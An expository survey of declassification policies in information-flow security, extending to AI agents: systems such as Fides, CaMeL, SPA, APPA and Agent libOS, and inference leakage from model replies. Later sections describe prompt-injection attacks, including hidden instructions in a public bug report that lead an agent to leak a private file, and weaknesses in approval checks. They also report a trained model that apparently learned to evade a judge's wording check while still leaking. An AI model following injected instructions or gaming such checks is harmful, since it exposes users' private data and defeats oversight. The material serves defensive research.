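A useless policy can pass three of the four tests. One example is what Sabelfeld and Sands call naive release, under which a program is secure if, for any two runs that start with the same low data, the observer sees the same thing in both or at least one run executes a declassification.

This policy is semantically consistent because rewriting code without declassifications changes neither what the observer sees nor which runs contain a release. It is conservative because, in a program without annotations, only the comparison of runs remains. It is monotonic because each new annotation can only exempt more runs from the comparison. Yet it accepts

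`l := declassify(0); l2 := h`

Every run declassifies the constant 0, which reveals nothing, and the program may then publish any secret. The policy exempts the whole run, so it does not protect secrets before the release either, yet it fails only the non-occlusion test.

Sabelfeld and Sands do not require every policy to satisfy every principle. Some definitions, for example, deliberately refer to a program's text and so cannot be semantically consistent. Sabelfeld and Sands treat a failure as a sign of a possible vulnerability, which the designer should either repair or explain.

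Non-occlusion is also difficult to establish. Mantel and Reinhard proved that one of their definitions satisfies the other three principles, but they argue that nobody can formally prove non-occlusion for a new definition. Such a proof would need an independent account of what counts as a leak, which is what the definition is meant to provide. One can only look for programs in which a release hides another leak, and finding none is weaker evidence than a proof.

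Passing all the tests would not have protected the card number either. An equivalence relation can express the shop's policy by treating two states as alike if they agree on the requested positions and on the four digits there. Such policies pass every test that applies to them, but the attacker can still request different positions next time. Robust declassification would stop the attacker from influencing the choice, but it would let the shop publish the whole number on its own initiative. A definition can therefore treat programs coherently, which is all the tests check, without covering the dimension that the attacker will exploit.

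### What and where

Mantel and Reinhard deal with two dimensions by imposing a separate condition on each. In their main example, mail arrives from a network, passes through a filter that looks for malware, and goes on to the reader. The filter also publishes whether each message was clean, so that others can compile statistics:

```
clean := no_malware(mail);
[public_result := clean];
if public_result then checked := mail else checked := 0;
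[inbox := checked]
```

The "where" policy lets mail reach the reader only through the filter. Without it, mail could arrive unchecked. The "what" policy lets the public learn the result of `no_malware(mail)` and lets only the reader see the mail itself. Without it, the filter could publish private messages. Neither policy requires the filter to hold back infected mail, although Mantel and Reinhard say one could write a policy that does.

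They also found a conflict between monotonicity and the ability to check parts of a program separately. Suppose that the only escape hatch is `h1 + h2`, and consider two pieces of code:

`h1 := 0`

`[l := h1 + h2]`

The assignment to `h1` releases nothing, and the marked statement releases what the policy permits, but running them in that order publishes `h2`. A definition that accepts each piece separately therefore cannot guarantee that secure pieces are secure when combined. A definition that rejects `h1 := 0` avoids this problem but violates monotonicity, because the assignment is secure under a policy with no escape hatches. Mantel and Reinhard offer a version of each kind and leave the choice to the user.

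Separate conditions leave a gap, as Askarov and Sabelfeld show with a company that may publish its average salary now and must disclose individual salaries if it goes bankrupt. The policy has to list the average and every salary as escape hatches. This program abuses it:

```
copy2 := h2; copy3 := h3;
h2 := h1; h3 := h1;
avg := declassify((h1 + h2 + h3) / 3);
h2 := copy2; h3 := copy3;
...
l1 := declassify(h1); l2 := declassify(h2); l3 := declassify(h3)
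```

If the salaries are 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000, the program publishes 30,000 as the "average", perhaps years before any bankruptcy. All of Mantel and Reinhard's conditions accept this program because each individual salary is on the list of permitted releases and each release happens at a marked statement. The conditions do not connect a particular release with a particular place in the program.

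Localized delimited release, Askarov and Sabelfeld's alternative, makes that connection by recording which expressions the program has declassified so far. Let *E* be this set at some point in a run, and compare runs from two low-equivalent starting states *s* and *t*. In outline, a secure program must meet two requirements at every stage:

- If *s* and *t* agree on every expression in *E*, the low data in the two runs must match.
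- The sets *E* in the two runs must either both distinguish *s* from *t* or both fail to.

In the bankruptcy example, *E* contains only the average when the program publishes its false figure. Swapping the salaries of 30,000 and 50,000 leaves the average at 40,000 but changes the published figure to 50,000, so the program fails. A program that publishes the real average and later publishes the salaries passes.

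Four short programs show how this definition differs from those it builds on:

| Program | Delimited release | Gradual release | Localized delimited release |
|---|---|---|---|
| `l := h; l := declassify(h)` | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| `l := declassify(h); l := h` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| `h2 := h1; l := declassify((h1 + h2) / 2)` | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| `x := h; h := 0; l := declassify(h); h := x; l := h` | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |

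Askarov and Sabelfeld accept the last program, where `x` is high and the secret leaks only after the marked release, because they aim to forbid releasing a piece of data before it is declassified and to allow releasing it at any time afterwards.

The new definition rejects the leak behind unreachable code, because an annotation that never runs adds nothing to *E*. However, it fails monotonicity, according to the paper that proposes it. The program `h2 := 0; if h then l := h2 else l := 0` publishes 0 whichever branch runs, so it passes. Changing `h2` to `declassify(h2)` in the first branch makes the program fail, because some runs now count the starting value of `h2` as released and others do not. The definition errs on the safe side here, since the program it rejects is harmless.

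The type system for delimited release can enforce the definition with one additional rule, which forbids declassification in branches that depend on a secret. Askarov and Sabelfeld left the "who" and "when" dimensions for later work.

### A policy for releasing a diagnosis

Many real releases depend on several conditions at once. Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg, in *Expressive Declassification Policies and Modular Static Enforcement*, consider a clinic that sends patients' diagnoses to insurers. A bookkeeper may release a diagnosis but not the doctor's notes. The record must be the latest version, and a doctor must have committed it as a firm diagnosis. The bookkeeper and the insurer's representative must both have valid credentials, and the audit log must already contain an entry for the release.

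They write such a policy as a flowspec, a statement of the form

flow pre *P* & A(*e*) mod *x*.

*P* is the condition that must hold when the release happens. A(*e*) means that two runs agree on the value of *e*, so *e* is the function of the secrets that may become known. The low variable *x* receives the result. For the clinic, in simplified notation, the policy is:

flow pre `committed ∧ latest ∧ logged ∧ bookkeeper_ok ∧ insurer_ok` & A(`diagnosis`) mod `out`

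A program that follows it might look like this, with the two people's credentials checked before it starts:

```
record := latest_version(patient);
if record.committed then
    add_to_log(bookkeeper, insurer, patient, record.version);
    out := declassify(record.diagnosis)
else out := "unavailable"
```

Checking the program takes three steps. First, a type checker examines everything except the marked assignment and rejects ordinary leaks. Second, a program verifier shows that *P* holds on every path to the release. It can derive `committed` from the `if`, `logged` from the line before the release, and `latest` from the specification of the function that fetches the record. The credentials are a precondition of the procedure, so the verifier has to check them wherever other code calls the procedure. The third step compares two runs of the marked assignment alone and confirms that they produce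 the same `out` whenever they agree on `diagnosis`.

Changing the program shows what each step contributes:

| Change | Step that detects it |
|---|---|
| Release `notes` in place of `diagnosis` | Comparing two runs, because records with the same diagnosis can have different notes |
| Write the log entry after the release | Verifying the condition, because `logged` is still false |
| Remove the test of `committed` | Verifying the condition |
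| Copy `diagnosis` to `out` without marking the release | Type checking |
| Overwrite `diagnosis` with `notes` before the release | Type checking, because no code may change a secret that a policy names |

Programs that pass all three steps satisfy conditioned gradual release. As in gradual release, the attacker's knowledge must stay the same at every visible step that is not a declassification. At a declassification, *P* must hold, and there is now a limit on what the attacker may learn:

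*K*(after the release) ⊇ *R*.

Here *R* is the set of starting states that fit everything the attacker has seen so far, lead to the same release with *P* true, and give *e* the same value as in the actual run. The attacker may therefore learn the current value of *e* but nothing further. If two patients have the same diagnosis but different notes, the insurer must not be able to tell from the release which notes are in the record.

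The definition closes gaps in the policies it combines. It still applies after a release, unlike noninterference "until", and it covers programs that never finish, unlike gradual release. Banerjee and colleagues prove that it satisfies conservativity and argue informally that it fits the other principles. They warn against taking semantic consistency too literally, because an attacker who sees every intermediate step could notice many ordinary compiler optimisations.

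One weakness concerns what an attacker learns from the fact that a release happens at all. Take the electronic wallet again:

`if h ≥ k then (h := h − k; l := declassify(l + k))`

Anyone who sees the release learns that the wallet contained at least `k`. But the program satisfies conditioned gradual release even if the policy includes no secret, because *R* contains only starting states that reach the release, and `h` is at least `k` in all of them. The type checker rejects such programs by forbidding releases inside branches that depend on a secret. The programmer can instead compute the amount to pay (`k` or 0) before releasing it, and the policy then has to include `h ≥ k`.

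Even then, the rule against changing a secret that a policy names would stop the wallet from paying, since each purchase reduces `h`. Banerjee and colleagues suggest dividing a program into sessions, but they left the details for future work. Each policy would refer to a secret's value at the start of the current session. A session for a log-in password would last until the user changes the password.

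The clinic's policy also relies on several unchecked assumptions. It requires a log entry but does not stop anyone from altering the log later. It requires a genuine insurance representative but not one from the patient's own insurer, so a rival company's employee could obtain the diagnosis. The attacker in the model cannot measure running time or power consumption. The policy addresses the "who" dimension only by checking credentials, and it does not limit an attacker's influence over which patient's record the program fetches.

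### Several owners, and recipients who remember

A single policy is awkward when several parties own the data and distrust one another. *Decentralized Delimited Release* (Magazinius, Askarov and Sabelfeld, 2011) combines "who" with "what" by using declassification policies that belong to different principals. A monitor checks the program as it runs, and principals can add policies during the run. A prototype for a small subset of JavaScript inserts the checks into the program itself. The monitor prevents laundering but also blocks some secure runs.

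A system that answers repeated requests needs a record of its earlier answers. *Confidentiality enforcement by hybrid control of information flows* (Biskup, Tadros and Zarouali, 2017) combines a type check for gradual release with a monitor that keeps such a record. The type check ensures that information leaves only through declassifications. At each declassification, the monitor computes what the recipient could infer from the new value and everything already sent. If the recipient could infer a forbidden fact, the monitor sends a less specific value, such as a range instead of an exact figure.

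The owner states what must remain secret, and the system decides how much of everything else it can release. Each forbidden fact is the set *S* of possible data states in which that fact is true. The system guarantees that at least one state the recipient still considers possible always lies outside *S*, so the recipient may suspect the fact but can never be certain of it.

This should stop the attack on the card number at the fourth purchase. The shop could declare every complete number a forbidden fact, and the monitor would have to withhold something before only one number remained possible. But the result depends on how the owner models the recipient's prior knowledge. One digit of a card number is a checksum of the others, so fifteen digits determine the sixteenth. If the owner leaves this rule out of the model, the monitor could release fifteen digits and still count ten numbers as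 possible. Biskup and colleagues require the owner to specify such background knowledge in advance.

### Policies with machine-checked proofs

Combined definitions are so intricate that experts can get them wrong. In 2018, David Naumann, who co-wrote the clinic example, co-wrote a framework in which annotations in the code express conditional releases. Its main proof had a significant flaw, which he and his co-authors announced when they presented the paper. *Assuming You Knew* (Naumann, 2026) gives a corrected version that the proof assistant Rocq has checked. Naumann used an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, to translate the definitions and complete the proofs, and in the process found mistakes in the corrections announced in 2018. Rocq checks every step of the argument, but people still have to judge whether the definitions capture what they want to protect.

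The framework aims to let people audit a policy without reading the program. Programmers write conditions in the code, and the framework turns them into a set *RP* of input sequences that the observer should not be able to rule out. A simplified form of the security condition is:

*K*(after an output) ⊇ *K*(before the output) ∩ *RP*.

Naumann's main example is a survey with a sensitive yes-or-no question. For each respondent, the program receives a true answer `p` and two random bits, `r1` and `r2`:

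`if r1 then out := p else out := r2`

If both bits are fair coin tosses, the published answer is yes three times in four for someone whose true answer is yes, and one time in four for someone whose true answer is no. A published yes therefore doesn't prove that a person's true answer is yes, but a researcher can still estimate how common a true yes is. The policy lets the public learn the random bits, but `p` only when `r1` is true.

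The proof does not cover whether the bits are random. If a faulty device always set `r1` to true, the program would publish every true answer and still satisfy the policy. The policy would also accept a program that published `r1` beside each answer, revealing which answers were genuine. Naumann says justifying such a policy requires a separate statistical argument about the inputs.

He makes the same point about passwords. A typical policy in his notation lets an observer learn whether a guess is correct if there have been fewer than ten guesses. That policy may be adequate for a long random password but not for a four-digit PIN. By design, the framework also excludes what an observer learns from whether the program produces another visible event, because preventing such leaks can be burdensome and restrictive.

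Other recent work extends the policies to richer programming languages. *Compositional security definitions for higher-order where declassification* (2026) adds flow locks to an existing type system for noninterference. Every type has its own policy, even inside compound data, so the two halves of a pair can have different policies. For example, a program could keep a customer's name and card number together and open a lock that releases only the name. As with earlier flow locks, someone still has to make sure that the program opens the lock at the right time.

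## Where can an AI agent's disclosures be checked and licensed?

In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or booking a room, and other software carries them out. An agent is most useful when it can act on private facts, but anyone who sees its actions then learns some of those facts. A release policy for agents therefore has to cover their actions as well as the text they write.

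### One bit from a calendar

Consider an assistant that answers meeting requests. It accepts a request exactly when its user is free:

`if free(slot) then reply := accept else reply := decline`

The calendar is secret (high), and the requester can see the reply (low). If two calendars differ only at 3 pm on Tuesday, the assistant replies differently to a request for that time, so it violates noninterference.

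An assistant told to keep the user's calendar confidential can still reveal when the user is busy. Suppose it accepts meetings when the user is free and otherwise says it cannot discuss the calendar. Anyone who knows this can infer from a refusal that the user is busy. Staying silent only when the user is busy reveals the same thing. A refusal protects the calendar only if the assistant would have refused whether or not the user was free, but an assistant that always refuses cannot arrange meetings.

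Random refusals help a little. If the user is free half the time and the assistant randomly declines half of the requests the user could have accepted, a refusal means the user is busy with probability 2/3 instead of certainty. But an acceptance still proves that the user was free, and the user misses half of the possible meetings.

The policy therefore has to permit the release of this bit, for example through the escape hatch `free(slot)`. But the requester chooses the slot. Someone who asks about every half-hour of a 40-hour week can reconstruct the whole calendar with 80 requests, much as the loop in the electronic wallet found the balance.

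### What crosses an agent's boundary

One could try to control such disclosures at the edge of the agent, where information passes from the inside to the outside. Andrew Critch has proposed a definition of exfiltration for any system with such an edge, which *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* explains in plain language. The definition divides the world at each time *t* into the system's interior *V*ₜ, its actions *A*ₜ, its perceptions *P*ₜ and the environment *E*ₜ. Exfiltration in one step is

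I(*P*ₜ₊₁, *E*ₜ₊₁ ; *V*ₜ | *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ, *E*ₜ).

This is a conditional mutual information. It measures how many bits the interior would add to a prediction of the next perceptions and environment, for someone who already knows the current actions, perceptions and environment. One can then combine the values from each step, for instance by taking their average or maximum.

In the calendar example, the interior contains the calendar and the reply is an action. Someone who already knows the reply gains nothing from the calendar when predicting what happens outside, because the calendar affects the outside world only through the reply. The exfiltration is therefore zero. The same is true if the assistant emails the entire calendar to a stranger, since the email is an action too. If the user is free in each slot with probability 1/2, independently of the others, the results are:

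| Event | What the outsider learns | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant accepts one request | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The assistant emails the calendar for all 80 slots | 80 bits | 0 bits |
| The outsider reads one slot directly from the assistant's memory | 1 bit | 1 bit |

*Formalizing «Boundaries»* compares exfiltration to mind-reading and distinguishes it from what other people learn from someone's words and actions. The definition captures this intended distinction. Like intransitive noninterference, it limits where information can leave the agent, but not what information leaves. An agent with no exfiltration discloses information only through its actions, so a disclosure policy can focus on those.

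### Labels on what the model has read

Most agents work in a loop. The model receives the user's request and a list of tools, which are functions such as `read_emails` and `send_message`. It outputs a tool call, and other software runs the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model processes before it outputs the next call. Because the model chooses each step during the run, a compiler has no finished program to check in advance.

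*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Fides that checks each tool call just before it happens. Every tool result carries a label that records who may read it and whether an outsider could have tampered with it. The context takes the strictest label of anything in it, so only someone who may read everything in the context may read what the model then writes. Every call the model asks for also takes the label of the whole context, because nobody can track precisely which parts of the context influenced the model's output.

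A sink is a place where data leaves the agent's control, such as an email, a web request or a shared document. Fides can enforce two rules on calls:

- A call with serious consequences may run only if the context that produced it is trusted.
- A call may send data to a sink only if everyone who can read from that sink may also read the data.

Costa and colleagues note that enforcing the rule about trust without the rule about readers gives a form of robust declassification. The agent may then release secrets only when no untrusted text is in its context, so one can assume that the release was intentional. But this leaves the model to decide what the user wants to release, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models sometimes misinterpret the user's intentions even when all their data are trusted. Enforcing both rules removes the model's discretion over what to release.

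The rules guarantee explicit secrecy, which covers the data a call sends but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of calls. Suppose the assistant has two tools without arguments, `accept()` and `decline()`. The rule about readers applies to the labels on arguments, so it blocks neither call, even though the choice between them reveals whether the user is free. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference but found it too strict, because it would essentially forbid an agent from calling any tool with publicly visible effects after calling one that might read secrets.

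### Why everything soon becomes secret

Labels on the context can only become stricter. Suppose that an agent works for Ana and reads three documents in turn:

| Step | Who may read the document | Who may read the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the team plan | Ana, Ben, Cara | Ana, Ben, Cara |
| Reads the salary file | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben |
| Reads Ana's medical letter | Ana | Ana |

If Ana now asks the agent to send Ben the lunch menu, the check blocks the message even if it contains nothing from the salary file or the medical letter. This problem, known as label creep, gets worse the longer an agent runs. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a context's label is too strict for a release, reading more data can't make the release permissible.

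Trust declines in the same way. Microsoft (2026) has added Fides as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft warns in the documentation that once an untrusted item enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless someone explicitly removes the item.

Costa and colleagues measured the cost on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in four simulated settings. In some runs, an attacker has hidden instructions in the data the agent reads. With the model GPT-4o and no attacks, the agents completed these percentages of the tasks:

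| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Adding checks to an ordinary agent roughly halved its success rate in the workspace setting and reduced it even more in banking and Slack. Success did not fall this way on the travel tasks because many of them use tools that the policy allows in an untrusted context.

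More precise labels are one possible remedy. Costa and colleagues cite a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which messages influenced a model's answer and then regenerates the answer from those messages alone, so the new answer needs only their labels. Fides instead keeps restricted data out of the context.

### Keeping data away from the planning model

When a tool returns data that would make the context's label stricter, Fides stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool without reading what it stands for. If a user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague, the model can request

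`send_message(to = colleague, message = #emails)`

and Fides inserts the emails when it makes the call. The emails keep their own label, so the rule about readers still applies to them. If the user wants a summary, a separate model with no access to tools reads the emails and puts its answer in another variable.

This fails when the next step depends on the contents. For example, an agent that must create a calendar entry if an email asks for a meeting has to find out whether the email asks for one. Fides can require the isolated model to answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no, and records that form in the label. A policy may then allow a yes-or-no answer but not free text. For the calendar assistant, the isolated model would read the calendar and answer whether the user is free, and the policy would let this one bit influence the reply.

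Costa and colleagues describe such answers as escape hatches because they carry so little information. Like any limit on quantity, though, limiting an answer's form does not control what the answer is about. Fides also does not add up capacities when it combines two labels. It keeps the form with the larger capacity, so a context with 80 yes-or-no answers has the same label as a context with one. A policy that checked only this label would not detect someone reconstructing the calendar slot by slot.

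With its checks on, Fides stopped every attack that Costa and colleagues counted as real, while 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks. They did not count attacks that only changed the wording of a text, such as a summary, without changing the agent's actions or leaking secrets. As the table shows, Fides also completed more tasks than the ordinary agent with checks, except in travel. Its average lead was 16% with o1, a model better at multi-step reasoning, and 8% with GPT-4o. But Costa and colleagues left fixed-form answers out of the version they tested because few tasks needed them. The results therefore support hiding data from the model, but they don't test releasing it one bit at a time.

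CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates the models more strictly. As Girrens and Wang (2026) explain in *SPA*, one model turns the user's request into a program before any tool runs, and never sees the tools' results. An isolated model interprets untrusted text but cannot change the program. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it. Each tool has its own policy on these records, which can require, for instance, that an argument come from a trusted source. Such policies can express conditions that a simple comparison of labels cannot, but the guarantee then depends on someone writing every tool's policy correctly. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states that both Fides and CaMeL trust the user, the planning model and the tools' code.

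### Rejecting a plan before it runs

Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, also has the model write a complete plan first. Its planning language has only six kinds of step, so a checker can trace every dependency in a plan before running it. The checker keeps a program-counter label, like the compilers in earlier sections. For the calendar assistant, the plan would be:

```
calendar := read_calendar();
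if calendar.tuesday_3pm = "free" then accept() else decline()
```

The calendar determines which branch runs, so the program-counter label inside both branches is high. If `accept` and `decline` may receive only low data, SPA rejects the plan and so catches the disclosure that explicit secrecy does not cover.

SPA also avoids the problem with refusals. It rejects the plan before the agent has opened the calendar, so the rejection reveals nothing about what the calendar contains. A system that checks calls during a run has to take more care, because a secret may determine whether the agent reaches a blocked call. SPA does not remove this risk entirely, since a tool error that depends on private data could still stop an approved plan halfway.

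SPA cannot declassify a value within a plan. The organisation that deploys it can instead allow `accept` and `decline` to receive high data, and the plan then passes. But this permission lets the tools receive any high data, not only the one fact they need. If `accept` also took a written message, the agent could put any calendar entry in it.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with the model GPT-5.4-nano. Without label checks, SPA completed 53.0% of the tasks and 0.4% of attacks succeeded. With label checks, SPA completed 29.0% of the tasks and no attack succeeded in 949 runs. Most of the security in this test therefore came from planning before reading any untrusted data, since that left only four successful attacks for the label checks to stop. Most of the drop in completed tasks came from the integrity rules, which rejected plans that used outside data in calls requiring trusted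 data. Many legitimate tasks use outside data this way, such as paying the amount on an invoice.

The test was also limited because it used a single known type of attack. Girrens and Wang say this does little to test attacks that stay dormant in an agent's memory until a later request. When they split the tasks into several requests, SPA with label checks completed 35.3% of them, and AgentDojo recorded a 0.2% attack success rate. That attack success rate includes two runs even though SPA had rejected the plan in both.

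### Asking someone to approve

When a check blocks a call, an agent can also ask a person to approve it. If the call would send secret data to a sink, the approval is a declassification. In Microsoft's version of Fides, developers can have the system request approval instead of blocking the call. The user then sees which tool the agent is trying to call and which label caused the problem.

Microsoft's documentation gives the example of an agent that handles bug reports. Hidden instructions in a public report lead the agent to read a private file and try to post its contents as a comment. The check blocks the comment because the file is private, and the user receives a request for approval. The tool that posts comments has a limit on secrecy but does not require a trusted context. If the user approves, that one click both releases the file and accepts the attacker's proposal. In the terms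 of robust declassification, it combines `declassify` with `endorse`. Microsoft describes these approvals as coarse and plans to explain the requests to users more fully.

User approval is useful only if the check prompts the user for it. By default, Microsoft's version treats the output of an unlabeled tool as untrusted and public, which is cautious about integrity but not about secrecy. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads salaries, the secrecy rule will neither block the release of the salaries nor prompt the user to approve it.

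Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, warn that asking people to verify every action tires them and that too few people are qualified to do it. If a tired user approves every request, the requests no longer limit what the agent can release.

APPA and Agent libOS are designed to make each approval narrower. In APPA, an approver may be a fixed rule, a person or a second model, which has to judge the content. A mandate set in advance limits what each approver can permit. An approval covers one exact call and does not change any labels. If Ana's agent gets permission to send Ben one figure from the salary file, the context stays as restricted as it was, and the next message to Ben needs its own approval.

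Before allowing a tool call, APPA works out what label the call would produce. For example, a tool might read a confidential ledger and email it to someone in one step. The context is still public before the call, so a system that checked only the current label would let the tool send the ledger. APPA also allows data to leave through a registered sanitiser, a trusted program that cleans the data, for instance by removing personal details. To inspect a suspicious document, an agent can create a temporary copy of itself that reads the document and returns one of a fixed set of answers. The document may still mislead the copy into returning a false answer, so somebody has to decide whether to trust it.

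Kravchenko and colleagues treat the model as untrusted. They prove that even if an attacker controls everything the model reads, the model cannot send data that the policy forbids unless an approver's mandate covers the release. The protection therefore depends on the quality of the mandates and the approvers' judgement. If a mandate covers any email to a customer, hidden instructions can still lead the model to propose a harmful email, which the approver has to catch.

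APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of the tasks in two test sets, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. If those runs were a random sample of attacks, the true attack success rate could be as high as about 0.2%. Real attackers choose their methods after studying the defence, so they may succeed more often than that.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for agents that can acquire new tools and continue working across many tasks. Very sensitive data may go to a sink that lacks clearance only if a person approves the delivery. Each approval works only once and covers a particular agent, recipient, message and set of source data, so it no longer applies if the agent changes the message.

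Agent libOS also separates the decision to release a secret from the decision to trust data, which Microsoft's approval can combine. A delivery must meet a minimum standard of integrity as well as the rule on secrecy, and permission to release a secret never makes untrusted data count as trusted. Zhang does not claim that this prevents hidden text from changing what the agent tries to do, or that it stops a recipient from passing the data on. In 12 runs with a real model on the main set of workflows, the agent completed every task and Zhang observed no safety failures. Zhang presents these results as describing only the tested configuration, not as estimates of how often the system would fail in general.

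The five systems place trust and control over releases in different hands:

| System | What it trusts | Who permits a release | What untrusted text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fides | The user, the planning model and the tools | The policy's author or, in Microsoft's version, the user | Distort summaries and fixed-form answers |
| CaMeL | The user, the planning model and the tools | The authors of the tools' policies | Supply values that those policies accept |
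| SPA | The user's request, the labels and the tools' policies | The organisation that deploys it, in advance | Supply values to tools that accept untrusted data |
| APPA | The monitor, the tools' declared behaviour, and registered approvers and sanitisers | A rule, a person or a model, for one exact call | Lead the model to propose a release within a mandate |
| Agent libOS | The runtime, its host and the human operator | The operator, for one exact delivery | Lead the model to request a release |

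These systems' success rates do not show which system is best, because the tests used different models, tasks and policies. They also do not show how well people approve releases. An approver who sees only the reply "accept" may not realise that it reveals a calendar entry. Agent libOS ties each approval to the source data as well as the message, so it records that connection, but the approver still has to understand what an outsider could infer from the message.

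### Checking before the agent receives the data

A database can also apply a policy before the agent sees any results. Summers and colleagues have built a prototype that automatically adds such checks to each query. One of their policies removes a row from a public user's results if fewer than three people contributed to that row. These checks apply to every agent that uses the database, and they prevent disclosure by keeping the removed rows from reaching the model.

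Removing a row is also a kind of refusal, and it can reveal information. Suppose a public report lists average salaries by department but leaves out the legal department. A reader who knows the policy, and knows that the department has staff, can infer that it has only one or two members. Checking each result separately can also miss what several results reveal together. For example, a department's average salary before and after a new colleague joins can reveal what that colleague earns, even if both averages satisfy the policy. To prevent this, the database would need to keep a record of its earlier answers, as Biskup and colleagues' monitor does.

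## Can a policy define what an AI agent may say?

A database can check whether at least three people contributed to an average because each query has a definite result. An AI agent often replies in sentences, and a reader may infer facts that the sentences do not state. Semantic declassification is the release of a natural-language statement derived from private records. A policy for it has to cover what readers can infer as well as what the agent writes.

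### What readers infer from a reply

In delimited release, an escape hatch is an expression with a value, such as `free(slot)`. Suppose a policy lets Ana's assistant reveal whether she is free at 3 pm on Thursday. The reply "No" releases only that value. But a language model might write:

"Ana is away every third Thursday until March and usually rests the next day."

The sentence does not mention an illness, but a reader may still guess that Ana is having chemotherapy. A different calendar could give `free(slot)` the same value but lead to a different sentence, so the reply releases more than the hatch permits.

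To check the assistant against this policy, a tester would have to compare its replies for every pair of calendars that agree on the permitted fact. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) gives a definition for such comparisons. It treats a model as a function that takes a prompt and a private context and gives a probability for each possible reply. A secret is a predicate, meaning a yes-or-no question about the context, such as whether Ana is ill. An adversary reads the model's harmless-looking replies and tries to answer the question. If each reply has the same probability whether the answer is yes or no, the adversary learns nothing. A policy could apply this test to one predicate, but a calendar contains the answers to more questions than anyone could list.

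*InferPriv* (2026) makes a similar comparison in experiments. It gives assistants routine tasks and compares their replies with those of a control that has no sensitive facts about the user in memory. A curious recipient who follows the rules then tries to infer the facts from the reply. Recipients inferred far more than the assistants stated directly. Instructing the assistants to protect privacy reduced both direct disclosure and inference, but recipients could still infer some of the facts.

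Checking replies against a list of forbidden facts misses many of these inferences. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trained a small model with a reward that depended on what an opponent could infer from its replies, and the trained model had a leakage rate of 19%. In another version, a judge compared each reply with the list of protected facts, no opponent tried to draw inferences, and the leakage rate was 42%. The model in that version had probably learned to avoid suspicious wording without learning to withhold the information.

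### Contextual integrity and the four dimensions

Whether an inference does harm depends on who makes it. Ana's doctor may know about her treatment, but a client who wants a meeting should not. Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity bases privacy on this point, holding that information should flow in ways appropriate to the setting.

*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) includes experiments on PrivacyLens, a test set that describes each flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the attribute and the transmission principle. For example, a doctor (sender) may send an insurer (recipient) the diagnosis (attribute) of a patient (subject) if the patient consents (transmission principle). These parameters only partly match the four dimensions of release. The attribute and subject describe what the agent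 releases, and the transmission principle often determines when it may do so. The sender and recipient identify the people involved, but the "who" dimension concerns who controls the release. A norm that lets doctors inform insurers does not prevent an attacker from choosing which patient's record a doctor sends. Contextual integrity also has no parameter for where in a program the release happens, but it does name the recipient and the subject, which the labels high and low do not.

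An agent still needs a way to apply these norms to a particular sentence, and it could use language models to do so. In *1-2-3 Check*, Li, Sun and colleagues divide the work among several models. One extracts the relevant facts, and another classifies them as private or public. They report 36% less leakage on a set of privacy tests, so most of the leakage remained.

### Choosing among prepared messages

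A policy doesn't have to judge arbitrary sentences if the agent may only choose from messages that an application has prepared. In *MNC*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) use a version of this approach called Minimum-Necessary Communication to control the messages that agents send to one another and to their tools, logs and memory.

In their main example, one agent knows when a user is unavailable and why, while a coordinating agent needs only a time for a meeting. The application prepares a finite set of candidate messages. A contract states which fields a message may contain, and here it permits only whether a slot is feasible and which slot the agent selected. For Ana, the candidates might be:

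| Candidate message | Does the contract allow it? | Is it enough to arrange the meeting? |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana has treatment on Thursday but can meet on Friday at 10" | No, because it gives the reason | Yes |
| "Ana is never free on Thursdays but can meet on Friday at 10" | No, because it describes her schedule | Yes |
| "Friday at 10" | Yes | Yes |
| "Request received" | Yes | No |

The system removes any candidate that the contract forbids or that is not enough for the task. It then sends the remaining candidate with the lowest estimated risk. The estimate can come from fixed rules or a trained model. In this example, only "Friday at 10" remains.

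A prepared message is much closer to an escape hatch than free text is. The selected slot has a definite value, so one can check whether two different calendars would lead to the same message. But the choice between messages can also reveal information. If the system sends most users' times automatically and asks for approval only when a calendar contains a medical appointment, the delay may suggest an illness. The tests by Xu and colleagues therefore include an attacker who sees which type of message the system chose and whether it failed to find one.

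The contract also limits what may happen to the message afterwards. It names a purpose and a recipient, sets a lifetime, and states where the recipient may forward the message and whether anyone may store it in memory. A reference monitor, a program that checks each operation before it happens, enforces these limits. If an agent derives a new message from this one, the new message's limits may be stricter but not looser. The lifetime works somewhat like an erasure policy, since agents cannot retrieve the message after it expires.

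### What the message and the monitor each contribute

Xu and colleagues tested the system on 200 scenarios with each of three language models, which gave 600 runs for each policy. Five attackers tried to infer the private facts. The measure of leakage is the best attacker's excess accuracy:

accuracy with the public result and the internal messages − accuracy with the public result alone.

A separate test gave the agents the same short text under each policy and counted how often forbidden later uses succeeded, such as forwarding the text or reading it after it had expired. The results were:

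| Policy | Task success | Excess accuracy | Forbidden later uses that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 0.373 | 0.326 | 0.976 |
| Reference monitor alone | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.008 |
| Rewrite the text, with no later limits | 0.325 | 0.063 | 0.999 |
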